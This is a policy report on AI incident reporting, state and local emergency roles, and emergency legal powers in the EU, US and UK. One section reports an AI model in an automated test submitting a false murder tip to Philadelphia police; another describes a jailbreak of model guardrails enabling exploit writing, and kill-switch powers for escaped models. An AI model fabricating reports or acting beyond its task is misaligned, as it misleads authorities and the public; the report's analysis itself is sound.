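| EU bank (DORA) | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; update within 72 hours of the first report; final report a month after the update | In force |
| EU hospital or grid operator (NIS2) | National cyber team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller report in 72 hours; final report a month later | In force through national laws |
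| EU seller of a high-risk AI system (AI Act) | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little effect before December 2027 |
| EU developer of a model with systemic risk (AI Act) | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty in force; exact deadlines come from a voluntary code |
| US critical infrastructure company (CIRCIA) | CISA | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom | Not in force |
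| US bank | Federal banking regulator | 36 hours | In force |
| UK bank | FCA and PRA | Immediately, for serious matters | In force |
| UK hospital or grid operator (2018 cyber regulations) | Health or energy authority | 72 hours | In force |
| UK critical third party | Financial regulators and affected firms | In phases | In force since July 2026 |

These duties apply only if the event meets the definition in each law. Most of the rules concern the security or availability of computer systems, so it may be unclear whether a bank has to report a fraud check that runs without faults but reaches wrong conclusions. DORA's four-hour limit also starts only when the bank decides that the incident is major, so a bank that takes three days to decide can still report on time.

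### Why the AI Act would add little for now

The AI Act deals with wrong answers more directly, but its reporting rule for AI products covers little yet. The Act's *Article 73* requires sellers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* left that article in place but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

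Even after those dates, the Act would not cover much of this example. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the bank's product is not on it. The grid operator's product would count only if it were a safety component, and according to the 2026 regulation, software meant solely to optimise performance is not one. Emergency triage is on the list, but if the triage tool is also a medical device, its seller would report harm to patients under the separate rules for devices and report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

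Another obstacle is that disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. An operator that balanced the grid by buying extra power could argue that nothing irreversible had happened.

Once a seller has reported, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule sensibly protects evidence, but engineers in a hurry might hesitate over whether restoring last week's version breaks it, and they might not know whom to ask. In the summer of 2026, only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, and the final guidance on reporting was almost a year late, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

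The model's developer has a separate duty, already in force, to report to the AI Office. The voluntary code of practice gives it two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*) and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)). Companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in press reports and let their customers' users report problems (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). The developer is therefore the organisation most likely to link the bank's incident to the hospital's, but it also has the most to lose from doing so.

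### The American rule that keeps slipping

The United States has been trying to create a single place to report serious cyber incidents. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024. The law required a final version by October 2025, but officials postponed it to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*) and then to September. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

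Other federal duties continue in the meantime. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Industry groups have asked for closer alignment, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

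CISA also released a new reporting form in November 2026. It hopes that better data will reveal links between events that would otherwise look separate, which the Monday example requires. But organisations use the form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, and to describe activity using a framework for attackers' behaviour. A hospital would therefore struggle to use it to report a bad triage tool.

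### What no regulator would see

In the Monday example, the financial supervisor has a report about rejected payments, the cyber authorities have one about triage, and the energy regulator has none. No regulator has a record of the update, because no general rule requires a developer to tell the authorities each time it changes a model. The only complete list of affected customers would be in the accounts of the developer and the software companies it supplies.

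Failures too small to report could be just as hard to see. Suppose the update makes each of 400 clinics send one extra patient a day to the wrong queue. None of them would have a serious incident, and several might not notice, but together they would misdirect 2,000 patients in a five-day week. Regulators need reporting thresholds because they could not read a form about every software error. These thresholds suit harm concentrated in one place, but a shared model can spread the same harm across many places.

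DORA's registers partly solve this problem. A financial supervisor that suspected a supplier could look up which other banks use it. Health and energy regulators have no industry-wide equivalent, and the banks' registers would not show which hospitals use the supplier.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under several laws. Companies would not have to enter the same details repeatedly, but each report would still go to its own authority, so somebody would have to compare the reports.

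### Forums without the power to give orders

Some British regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its members are the FCA, the competition authority, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator. They share research and try to give companies consistent advice on technology, including AI. The forum is voluntary and has no legal powers of its own, so it can't direct its members or a developer. It also has no health or energy regulator, so in a British version of the example, the bank would be the only organisation in trouble that a forum member supervises.

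The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has a firmer legal basis. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. It can place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It can also recommend stricter standards to a financial regulator, which must adopt them or explain why not. These powers suit a risk that builds up over years, but they are too slow for a sudden model failure, and the council cannot order a regulator to act immediately. Its power to place companies under supervision covers those that mainly do financial business, so a software developer would be an odd fit.

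Neither body was designed to run an emergency, so it would be unfair to judge them on that. They could still be useful if their members used them to agree in advance on what to tell one another. The bank's supervisor might then call the health authority on Monday evening because the procedure required it, without waiting for evidence that the problem had spread.

### Models that find software flaws

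Authorities moved faster in 2026 when the danger was an attack. In April, AISI judged that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. Britain's technology ministry and Cabinet Office responded with an open letter to business leaders, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). By June, the European Systemic Risk Board had issued its formal warning that such models could threaten the whole financial system.

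The US Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws made a finance ministry the coordinator of the response to a problem that affects hospitals and utilities as much as banks, because they often run the same software. The Treasury has close links with large banks and good reason to worry about them, but it has much less contact with the people who maintain a hospital's computers.

### Knowledge of the harm and knowledge of the cause

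The argument for leaving the response to sector regulators is that the same fault requires different action in each industry. A hospital can tell nurses to ignore the triage tool if enough of them are on duty. A bank may have to choose between blocking genuine customers and letting some fraud through. A central AI body would know little about either choice. POST records that hospitals postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures after a cyberattack on one National Health Service supplier in June 2024. Only people who knew the patients could sensibly decide whom to treat first.

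The argument for a central body is that good decisions in each industry may not fix the cause. The hospital, the bank and the grid operator could all respond well while the developer sent the same faulty update to another thousand customers.

Much of this second argument is about sharing information. Suppose each of three regulators has an independent 30 per cent chance of tracing its own problem to the model on the first day. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If regulators share their findings immediately, each has that 66 per cent chance of learning of the model's role that day, instead of 30 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that regulators could gain a great deal from a shared desk that reads every report, even if it has no power to command anyone.

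Once the regulators knew the cause, somebody would still have to deal with the developer. The regulator with the strongest legal power over a supplier might end up acting for everyone, whether or not it wanted to. If British financial regulators directed a designated cloud company to restore an earlier version of a model to protect banks, the change might also affect hospitals that had already adjusted to the newer version. The regulators would have no duty to supervise those hospitals and might not know which ones they were.

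## State and local agencies in an AI incident

City, county or hospital staff would often be the first public employees to deal with the harm from a faulty model, though sector regulators might receive the first formal report. Suppose a county ambulance service uses an AI product to rank emergency calls, and a bad update starts ranking heart attacks below sprained ankles. The call handlers would have to notice the problem, go back to paper cards and find extra staff, probably before anyone in the capital had heard of it.

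### Why emergencies start locally

In the United States, the states have general responsibility for public safety, and their cities and counties run most police, fire and ambulance services. The UK government's list of lead departments starts from the principle of subsidiarity, which leaves most emergencies to the emergency services, local councils and companies such as utilities. Central government steps in when an emergency is too large or complex for them. Because Britain is a unitary state, Parliament could give ministers responsibility for every emergency, but it has not done so.

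The two countries have ended up with similar arrangements because the people who can act in the first hour are already nearby, and they know which care home has a generator and which road floods.

This arrangement depends on local responders asking for help when they can no longer cope. When counties share an AI model, it has the same weakness as a reporting threshold. If the model failed, 20 counties could each manage with paper cards and overtime, and none would have a reason to call the state.

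### Asking the president for help

Presidential declarations under the Stafford Act release federal disaster money. According to FEMA's *Stafford Act*, the president can declare some emergencies without a request, but can declare a major disaster only if a governor or tribal chief executive requests it and certifies that the state or tribal government and its local governments are overwhelmed.

An AI failure that caused no physical damage would probably not count as a major disaster under federal law. The definition in OpenJurist's *42 USC 5122* covers only natural catastrophes and, regardless of cause, fires, floods and explosions, and the damage must be severe enough to justify federal aid. Misdirected ambulances, for example, do not qualify. If an AI agent blacked out a city and the blackout led to large fires, the fires might qualify even though the blackout did not.

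The definition of an emergency is much broader. It covers "any occasion or instance" in which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe. Before 1988 it was a list of hazards such as hurricanes and explosions, ending in "other catastrophe", according to the historical notes published by GPO, the government's printing office. Congress replaced the list with the present wording and, in the same law, removed "other catastrophe" from the definition of a major disaster. An unusual hazard therefore fits more naturally in the emergency category.

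The blackout of August 2003, which a software bug in an Ohio utility's alarm system helped cause, is a fairly close precedent. President George W. Bush responded by declaring an emergency in New York rather than a major disaster.

The ambulance example would pass the test easily if people were dying and the state had run out of staff. Banks wrongly rejecting customers' payments would be a harder case, because it is unclear what FEMA could supply. An emergency declaration also brings less aid than a major disaster declaration. The aid is initially limited to $5 million, though the president can exceed that after deciding that more is needed.

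The president's power to act without a governor's request may not help much, because it applies where the main responsibility is federal, as it was when a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. A failure of a private company's model in county ambulance services does not clearly qualify, so several governors might each have to work out what was happening and send a request.

### Help from other states

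States can also help one another without waiting for the federal government. All 50 belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. Once a governor has declared an emergency, the state can ask other members for people and equipment. The receiving state directs the visiting workers, recognises their professional licences and pays the costs. States used the compact to send tens of thousands of people to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina.

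The compact explicitly covers technological hazards, so an AI failure would fit its terms better than the federal definition of a major disaster. Borrowed nurses and call handlers could keep a hospital or ambulance service running while its software was down.

Mutual aid between states relies on some of them having people to spare. A hurricane leaves most of the country untouched, but a faulty AI model could disrupt hospitals in 30 states on the same morning. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact lets each state keep what it needs for its own residents. Few states employ engineers who can examine a large model, so borrowing staff from a neighbour would do little to find the fault.

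### Local resilience forums and devolved governments

In England and Wales, local agencies plan for emergencies through local resilience forums, each covering a police area. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the police, fire and ambulance services, councils and health bodies must assess risks and write plans, while utilities, phone companies and transport operators have lighter duties, mainly to cooperate and share information. A forum has no legal power to direct its members. In an emergency, the members' senior staff meet as a strategic coordinating group, often chaired by a police officer.

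AI developers are in neither group. A forum can therefore ask its water company what would happen if a pumping station failed and expect an answer, but it can't expect one from the company whose model ranks ambulance calls. It would have to ask the ambulance service to ask its supplier, or go through a ministry.

A forum could also find it hard to choose which ministry to contact. In the UK government's list, disruption of the emergency services in England has three leads: the Home Office for police and fire, the health ministry for ambulances and the transport ministry for the coastguard. If all these services used the same call-handling product, one forum could report the same fault to three ministries. The local government ministry, which often helps other departments deal with local responders, would be a sensible single point of contact.

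Leadership is also divided between the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The devolved governments lead on devolved matters, while the UK government leads on reserved ones and works with them where appropriate. For example, the UK energy ministry would lead on a failure of Great Britain's power network, but the Scottish Government would lead on its effects on Scottish schools.

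Responsibility for a faulty model would probably be split in the same way. UK ministers would have a better chance of making the developer act, and the devolved governments would decide how their hospitals and schools managed without the model. When a crisis in a devolved area crosses a border, the governments are supposed to work together. The list has no rule for cases where the Scottish government wants to keep a model running for another day and the UK government wants it withdrawn that night.

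### What California and New York require

Two American states have given their agencies a formal role in AI incidents by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report such incidents to the state.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
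| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |

Governor Hochul signed the final version of the New York law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This version brought some of the main definitions closer to California's but kept the shorter deadline.

The trigger is high. In California, it includes harm from a "catastrophic risk" and loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definition also covers only certain types of risk, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower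 Protections in SB 53*. A bad update that sent ambulances to the wrong calls might therefore not count, even if several patients died.

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. But Davis Wright Tremaine describes the urgent warning as going to "appropriate authorities", so the developer would have to decide which agency was appropriate when the agencies themselves might not know.

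An incident report's usefulness depends partly on which office receives it. California's office is the state's emergency manager, so its staff can alert counties, bring state agencies together and ask for mutual aid. New York's office will be part of a financial regulator, which should help with enforcement. The regulator knows banks and insurers well, but it would have to call the state's emergency managers before anyone could help a hospital.

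The reports would be short. In both states, they must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. They don't have to list affected customers, so an official in Sacramento could learn that a model had caused deaths and still not know which counties used it.

The Institute for Law & AI also finds it unclear what will happen after a report reaches California's office. The office can pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests and that legislators and the governor may get redacted copies. From 2027 the office will publish a summary of the incidents it hears about, which will be useful for planning but too late to help a county respond to an incident in progress.

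The California law lets any member of the public submit a report, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. A hospital manager who suspects a faulty model therefore does not have to wait for its developer to report first.

New York's office can approve federal rules as another way for developers to meet the state's reporting duty, according to Davis Polk. Filing one federal report would save a developer time in a crisis. But if that report replaced the state reports, the federal government would need to send copies to the states, because they would have to look after most of the people affected.

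### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model claimed in the message to have seen someone matching a description near a street named on the page. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not ban submitting forms.

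The tip ended up in spam and never reached the unit that vets such information. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found it on 28 September, stopped the automated test and told the police on 7 October. The two sides met the next day. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, but then found it in the website's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

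The warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not notice what its model had done for the first 72. A rule like New York's, which requires notice within 72 hours of discovery, would have cut the total only to 75 days, while better monitoring of the test would have shortened it far more.

The last nine days are harder to excuse. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Although a company has good reason to check its facts before calling the police, the police at first needed to know only that a tip sent on a certain night was false. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those nine days looking for an invented suspect.

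Anthropic chose to notify Philadelphia, and neither state law would have required even this notice. Nobody died or was injured, New York's law was not yet in force, and a report to California's emergency office would not have reached a police department in Pennsylvania.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers other cases that involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it not to. That protects those agencies, but a city with similar software would not learn from the report that it should check its own records. A state emergency office could warn such cities privately if companies routinely told it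 about incidents below the catastrophic threshold.

### Are first responders ready?

Local services would also have to deal with attacks that people planned with AI. In a covert test in spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got four widely used chatbots to produce feasible attack plans. The chatbots assembled existing information within hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

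The test measured only the chatbots, so it is weak evidence about how ready police and ambulance crews are. It suggests that local police could have less time to notice someone preparing an attack. Once an attack had happened, responders might face much the same emergency as before, and their existing training would still apply. Carey (2026) reported in EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that the results raised questions about preparedness and that a senator planned a hearing in January. Exercises with crews would answer those questions better.

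### Local discretion when the fault is elsewhere

The case for having one central body deal with the developer is even stronger at the state and local level, because no developer could easily negotiate with 500 counties that all had different demands.

Ambulance services differ in how quickly they can safely switch off an AI model. A city service with 40 call handlers on duty might manage without it immediately, while a rural service with two people on the night shift might need until morning to bring in help. A national order to disconnect at midnight would be safe in the city but could kill people in the rural county. If the order were a mistake, it would also affect every service at once.

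Local discretion is easiest to defend when a bad choice would do only local harm. If the rural service keeps using its faulty product overnight and assigns someone to check every ranking, the risk falls mainly on its own patients, and its managers are best placed to judge it. The case for uniform orders is much stronger when an AI agent spreads from one network to another, because one county's delay could let the agent back into neighbouring counties' systems.

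For a faulty model, a reasonable compromise would be a national instruction to disconnect by a fixed time, with a short extension for any service that reports a specific danger to patients and says how it will check the model's answers. These reports would also give the national body a list of the places most likely to need extra staff.

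## Emergency laws a government could use in an AI crisis

Few of the bodies that might want a company to withdraw a faulty model can legally order it to. A body that has that power could end up in charge, even if the plan names a different lead. The power is usable only if it covers the event, applies to the company and takes effect within hours. The clearest test so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Commerce controlled the main decision but did little of a lead agency's other work.

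### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's broadest emergency law is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary laws before Parliament has voted on them. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. It lists the kinds of damage to human welfare that count, including death, injury, property damage, and disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy.

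The definition suits AI quite well because, outside war and terrorism, the cause doesn't matter. A bad update that stopped card payments or sent patients to the wrong clinics could qualify. So could an escaped model that threatened something on the list. A fall in share prices would be harder to fit, since people can lose a lot of money while the supply of money continues normally.

Ministers must also meet a test of necessity. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and new rules must be urgently needed to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it. If existing law would work in time, ministers must use it instead. Each new rule must also pass a test of proportionality, which requires it to be appropriate to the part of the emergency it deals with and no more drastic than that part justifies.

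The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including seizing property and banning specified activities, but they cannot ban strikes, introduce conscription or change the Human Rights Act. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and both Houses then have seven days to approve them. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The courts can strike down the regulations at any point.

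Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19. In an AI emergency, the main difficulty would be enforcing the regulations against the developer, which is probably in California. The regulations apply in the UK, and the heaviest punishment they can create is three months in prison or a fine. Ministers would find it easier to order British banks and data centres to stop running a model than to make its developer repair it. Unless officials already had a draft, lawyers would also have to write the regulations while the fault spread.

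The Act is a partial exception to the idea that leadership follows legal power. Regulations under the Act can give powers to a named minister or official, so the government would have to choose who was in charge before anyone had those powers.

### The case for new British powers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. Officials could not compel AI companies to share information or restrict public access to their models. They relied heavily on voluntary commitments, which the centre called "imperfect and fragile", according to a law firm's summary, Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

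The centre made 34 proposals for a planned AI bill. The most important would let the government demand information from AI companies during an emergency, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might find the levers they pull are "not really attached to anything".

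The finding is slightly overstated if taken literally, because emergency regulations could probably make a UK data centre hand over its logs. It is more convincing as a claim about speed and about companies abroad. Shaffer Shane wanted officials to be able to act within hours, which is difficult if they must first decide whether a general law applies and then draft rules under it.

History gives some support for preparing the law early. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that Britain could not have written or carried out the War Book of 1939, its plan for moving the government onto a war footing, without emergency powers that already existed. The 1939 plan also built on earlier War Books going back to 1911.

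### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Much of the debate has since moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025. It would extend the existing cyber rules for essential services to more of the companies that supply them with computing. Regulated organisations would send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), data centres and some other providers would then have to identify the customers likely to have been affected and keep them informed. A hospital might therefore learn about a supplier's problem from the supplier instead of having to infer it from errors in its own systems.

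The original UK cyber bill had little to do with AI. In July 2026 parliamentarians complained of an "AI-shaped hole", as Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*.

Several people have tried to fill this gap. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled a Commons amendment that would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. The minister could order a data centre, or an AI system running in one, to be shut down. The aim, according to Computer Weekly, was to deal with a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The power to shut down a single AI system would be more useful, because closing a whole data centre could also cut off unrelated hospital records and payrolls.

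Peers called for a similar "kill switch" in September. The UK Parliament list of amendments also includes a clause proposed by Lord Clement-Jones that would give AISI powers of inspection and enforcement. This would give legal power to the body with the government's best technical knowledge of AI models, though AISI would have to become more like a regulator.

Ministers were by then exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was also considering how organisations could report near misses.

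The UK government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Its stated purpose is to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers carry out tests and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model. These powers would be most useful before an emergency, when officials have time to read test results. Withdrawing a model quickly during an emergency requires a different kind of order.

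It has also become less clear who would use the bill's separate power to give directions when national security is at risk. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Lloyd of Effra that would remove the words "on the Secretary of State" from the bill's outline of that power. The government had abolished DSIT a month earlier, so the change may be meant to let a minister in another department use the power. If legal power does decide who leads, it matters who holds this one.

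The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. Earlier in November, a Lords committee warned that the bill fell short and that the government's legislation was "not keeping pace", according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

### Four American emergency laws

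The United States has more emergency laws than Britain, but Congress wrote them for other purposes, such as sanctions, weapons production and wartime broadcasting. The Stafford Act funds disaster relief but gives the president no power over an AI developer. Four other statutes come closer to giving the president that power.

| Law | Trigger | Who acts and what they can order | Duration | Main check |
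|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares a national emergency, which the Act does not define | The president can use emergency powers in other statutes, and must name them | One year, renewable | Congress can end it, but the president can veto the attempt |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | The president, usually through the Treasury or Commerce, can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | As long as the emergency | Congress, as above, and the courts |
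| Defense Production Act (1950) | A national defence need, which can include protecting critical infrastructure | The president and departments can put government orders first and demand information | Most powers expire unless Congress renews them | Congress and the courts |
| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | For radio, war, disaster or another national emergency; for wires, war or a threat of war | The president can close or take over stations and networks | Wire powers end within six months of the war or threat | Congress and the courts |

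The National Emergencies Act lets the president activate more than 100 powers in other laws by declaring a national emergency. The Act alone would not let the president give an AI company any instructions.

The economic powers law would suit an attack by foreign hackers using AI agents, because the president could freeze their assets and stop American companies from renting them servers. It is poorly suited to a faulty American model, because it covers threats from abroad. It also exempts "informational materials" and personal communications. Federal judges relied on those exemptions in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

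The Supreme Court narrowed the same law in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026, holding by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The president can still block transactions, which the statute expressly allows. But the ruling suggests that the justices won't readily read a major new power into a few general words, and in an AI emergency the government would probably need them to.

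The government can use the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. Officials might use it to make a cloud company set aside computing power for engineers examining a failed model, or to demand the developer's test results. President Biden based his reporting order on the Act. But the Act is mainly for getting things made and delivered, and it does not clearly let the government order a company to stop supplying a model.

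Section 706 gives the president only limited power to shut down the internet. Data centres depend on cables, and the president can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A model that was misrouting ambulances would not justify such a proclamation. Even in wartime, a company could dispute whether a data centre is a facility for "wire communication".

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made it riskier for agencies to stretch old statutes in this way. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but now they must decide the best reading themselves.

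### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

The government used none of these four laws when it forced a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

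The concern was that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. An American company reportedly told senior officials that users who did this could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

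The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters).

On 26 June, a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

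The letter's legal basis was open to challenge. The letter relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown could find no earlier case in which Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

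An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Such cases are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review. A challenger has to show that Commerce went beyond the Act or violated the Constitution.

### Why an export agency acted

The Commerce Department could act immediately and on its own. It often stops shipments of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers by sending companies "is-informed" letters, which tell them privately that they need a licence. It can send these letters without a declared emergency, public notice or a vote.

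It doesn't need other departments' agreement either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. However, the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies requires the president to run an interagency process to identify them, so a court might ask whether AI models had gone through it.

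Commerce also had some of the necessary expertise. Kessler said his bureau had not done the technical assessment and pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. Few other agencies could both test the model and issue an order to its maker.

The choice of law affected what the order required. If criminals could get around the guardrails, American criminals could too, so a sensible order would have required Anthropic to fix the weakness or suspend the dangerous functions. But an export agency normally makes rules about foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the order's wording and still left the weakness available to every American in the United States.

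The episode partly supports the prediction about legal power. Commerce made the decision that mattered, even though it had a minor part in the president's June order on AI. But Commerce did not inform the public, who learned of its decision from Anthropic. The government was also trying to prevent misuse rather than manage a disaster, so nobody had to find extra nurses or keep payments moving. In a real emergency, Commerce might control the model while another body ran the rest of the response.

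A power can also influence companies even if the government never uses it. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month because the government asked it to, according to DW. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. This gives Commerce influence over developers that does not appear in any plan for an AI emergency.

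### The danger of abuse

Critics fear that a government with broad emergency powers will use them against companies it dislikes or keep them long after the danger has passed. They have reason to worry, since successive American presidents renewed President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year, and it was still in force 46 years later.

The June letter raised the first fear because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the government had singled the company out. Just Security pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and the steps needed to remove it. Several members of Congress also objected to making policy through private letters. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded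 in technical facts".

In Britain, Smith complained that the October amendment gave ministers very broad discretion and came so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. She also warned that more regulation could delay access to the best models, which British companies need for cyber defence. She cited research that found 7 per cent of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures predate the amendment, so they don't measure how much delay this power would add.

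A shutdown power might also achieve less than its supporters hope. If a minister switched off a model in British data centres, it could keep running in American ones, so British users would lose a service while the danger continued. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the argument that British companies also need to depend less on foreign technology.

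Safeguards are the usual response to fears of abuse, but some delay emergency action more than others. Requiring a vote or a public consultation before an order could take days. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act avoids that initial delay by setting a seven-day deadline for a vote afterwards. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days without any vote. Under a similar seven-day rule, the administration would have had to defend them to Congress or let them lapse by about 19 June.

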